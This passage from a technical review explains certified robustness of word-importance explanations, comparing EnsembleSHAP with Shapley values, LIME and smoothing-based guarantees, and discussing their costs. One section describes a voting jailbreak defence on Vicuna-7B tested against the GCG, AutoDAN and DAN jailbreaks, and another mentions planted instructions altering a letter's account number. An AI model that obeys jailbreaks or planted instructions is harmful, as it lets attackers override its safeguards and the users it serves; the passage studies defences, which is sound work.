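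The Shapley values in this comparison explain the base model, although the ensemble gave the answers. Explaining the ensemble would have taken about a million runs per text (1,000 altered texts with 1,000 votes each), or 28 hours at ten runs a second. The Shapley explainer also had only 1,000 runs per text, enough for about four random orderings of a 230-word review, so noise probably accounts for much of its poor result on IMDb. Exact Shapley values for the ensemble would have ranked the words in the same order as exact EnsembleSHAP scores. The experiment therefore shows that the ensemble's own votes explain it better than a noisy explanation of a related model does, but it doesn't show that EnsembleSHAP improves on Shapley values in general.

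The same caution applies to deletion tests. Wang and Jia deleted the 20% of words that each method ranked highest in unattacked long reviews. The ensemble's label flipped for 70% of the reviews with EnsembleSHAP, 60% with a linear method called ContextCite and 28% with KernelSHAP. On film-review sentences, the figures were 68%, 68% and 66%. ContextCite and KernelSHAP explained the base model rather than the ensemble.

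A second group of tests used a jailbreak defence built on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot from 2023. The defence makes 500 copies of the prompt, each with a random 40% of the words removed, and labels the chatbot's response to each copy "harmful" or "non-harmful" by looking for keywords. It rejects the prompt if more than 10% of the labels are "harmful". For rejected prompts from three jailbreak methods, Wang and Jia measured how many of the ten top-ranked words belonged to the harmful request inside the prompt.

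| Jailbreak method | Shapley values | LIME | EnsembleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| AutoDAN | 0.306 | 0.335 | 0.434 |
| DAN | 0.137 | 0.332 | 0.378 |

EnsembleSHAP again had the advantage of explaining the system that made the decision. With a list of 20 words, LIME was slightly ahead on GCG, at 0.516 against 0.510. The certificate doesn't apply to this defence, because the theorem assumes the most common label wins, whereas here 10% of the votes are enough.

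Wang and Jia tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most recent model in their experiments, on two newer jailbreak methods, using ten-word segments as units and 200 subsets per prompt. Deleting the top 20% of segments changed the verdict for 88% and 94% of prompts, but they report no random baseline.

### Guarantees that come from smoothing

Smoothing replaces a model with its average over many randomly altered inputs, and voting on partial texts is one form of it. Several other guarantees for explanations also rely on smoothing, but they cover different properties.

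*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) gives the earliest guarantee, for saliency maps averaged over noisy copies of an image. The guarantee bounds how many of the top-ranked pixels a small change to the image can displace. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives a guarantee for each pixel by treating an explanation as a map that sorts pixels into classes. Both guarantees address prediction-preserving attacks. The bounds by Lin and colleagues do too, but they are too loose to be much use for text.

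*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats the top-ranked words as the explanation and calls it stable if adding other words from the text back doesn't change the model's answer. To guarantee this, the method averages the model's outputs over random versions of the text that keep each word with probability λ. If the smoothed model's top two labels differ in probability by g when its input is only the explanation, adding back up to g/(2λ) words cannot change its answer. With λ = 0.25 and g = 0.8, the bound is 1.6, so the certificate covers one added word. Since g can't exceed 1, no certificate at this λ can cover more than two.

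Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, relax this guarantee by adding random sets of up to r words to the explanation and estimating the share that leave the answer unchanged. About 150 model runs are enough to estimate the share to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, for any model and any r. But a high share can hide an addition that flips the answer. Suppose an explanation lists 10 of a review's 40 words and leaves out "not", the only word whose return would flip the answer. Of the 31 ways to add at most one word, including adding none, 30 keep the answer, so the explanation is 97% stable. When Jin and colleagues compared explainers on tweets with RoBERTa, the explainers' stability rates were hard to tell apart, although on images LIME and SHAP were clearly more stable than gradient methods.

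| Guarantee | What it promises | Kind of attack covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* | Most top-ranked pixels stay on top | Prediction-preserving, images only |
| *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* | Each certified pixel keeps its status | Prediction-preserving, images only |
| Xue and colleagues; Jin and colleagues | Adding back a few of the text's own words keeps the answer, always or usually | None, since the attacker's words are already in the text |
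| *CluCERT*; *AdaptDel* | A few edits don't change the answer | Explanation-preserving and dual, by ruling out a changed answer |
| Wang and Jia | If a few edits change the answer, the explanation lists some of them | Explanation-preserving and dual |

None of these gives a useful guarantee against prediction-preserving attacks on text. The counting argument behind EnsembleSHAP could supply one, although Wang and Jia don't develop it. It limits how far an unaltered word's score can move, whether or not the answer changes. In the 20-word example, altering one word moves any other word's score by at most 0.008, on a scale from 0 to 0.05, so two unaltered words whose scores differ by more than 0.016 can't swap ranks. The altered word's own score could still move anywhere on the scale.

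### What the guarantee costs

Voting requires many model runs for every answer. Wang and Jia used 1,000 base-model runs per text for ordinary use and 10,000 for certificates. At ten runs a second, 10,000 runs take about 17 minutes, though they can be done in parallel. EnsembleSHAP reuses these runs, so it adds almost no computation for an operator who already uses such a vote as a defence. Anyone else would have to replace their model with a voting ensemble.

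Accuracy also suffers, because the base model rarely gets any given pair of words together. If a 20-word review says "not bad" and each subset keeps four words, only about 16% of the subsets containing "bad" also contain "not". In the rest, "bad" looks like a complaint. Even after fine-tuning on masked text, the BERT ensembles were right on only 79% of the film-review sentences, 85.5% of the long reviews and 91% of the news items. Keeping more words would improve accuracy but weaken the certificate, because each altered word would then appear in more subsets. Jin and colleagues found the same trade-off in the method of Xue and colleagues. The settings that gave the strongest certificates significantly lowered accuracy, while mild smoothing kept most of the accuracy and still made explanations more stable.

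The theorem also needs a fixed set of labels to count votes for. A chatbot asked to draft a letter will write a different letter for nearly every partial prompt, so no answer would win the vote. An operator can instead hold the vote on one property of the output, such as whether a review recommends accepting a paper, but the guarantee then covers only that property. A vote on some other property of the letter would not protect against a planted instruction that changed an account number in it. The guarantee also doesn't cover text that appears in every partial prompt, such as fixed instructions, because the proof counts only words that the sampling can remove.
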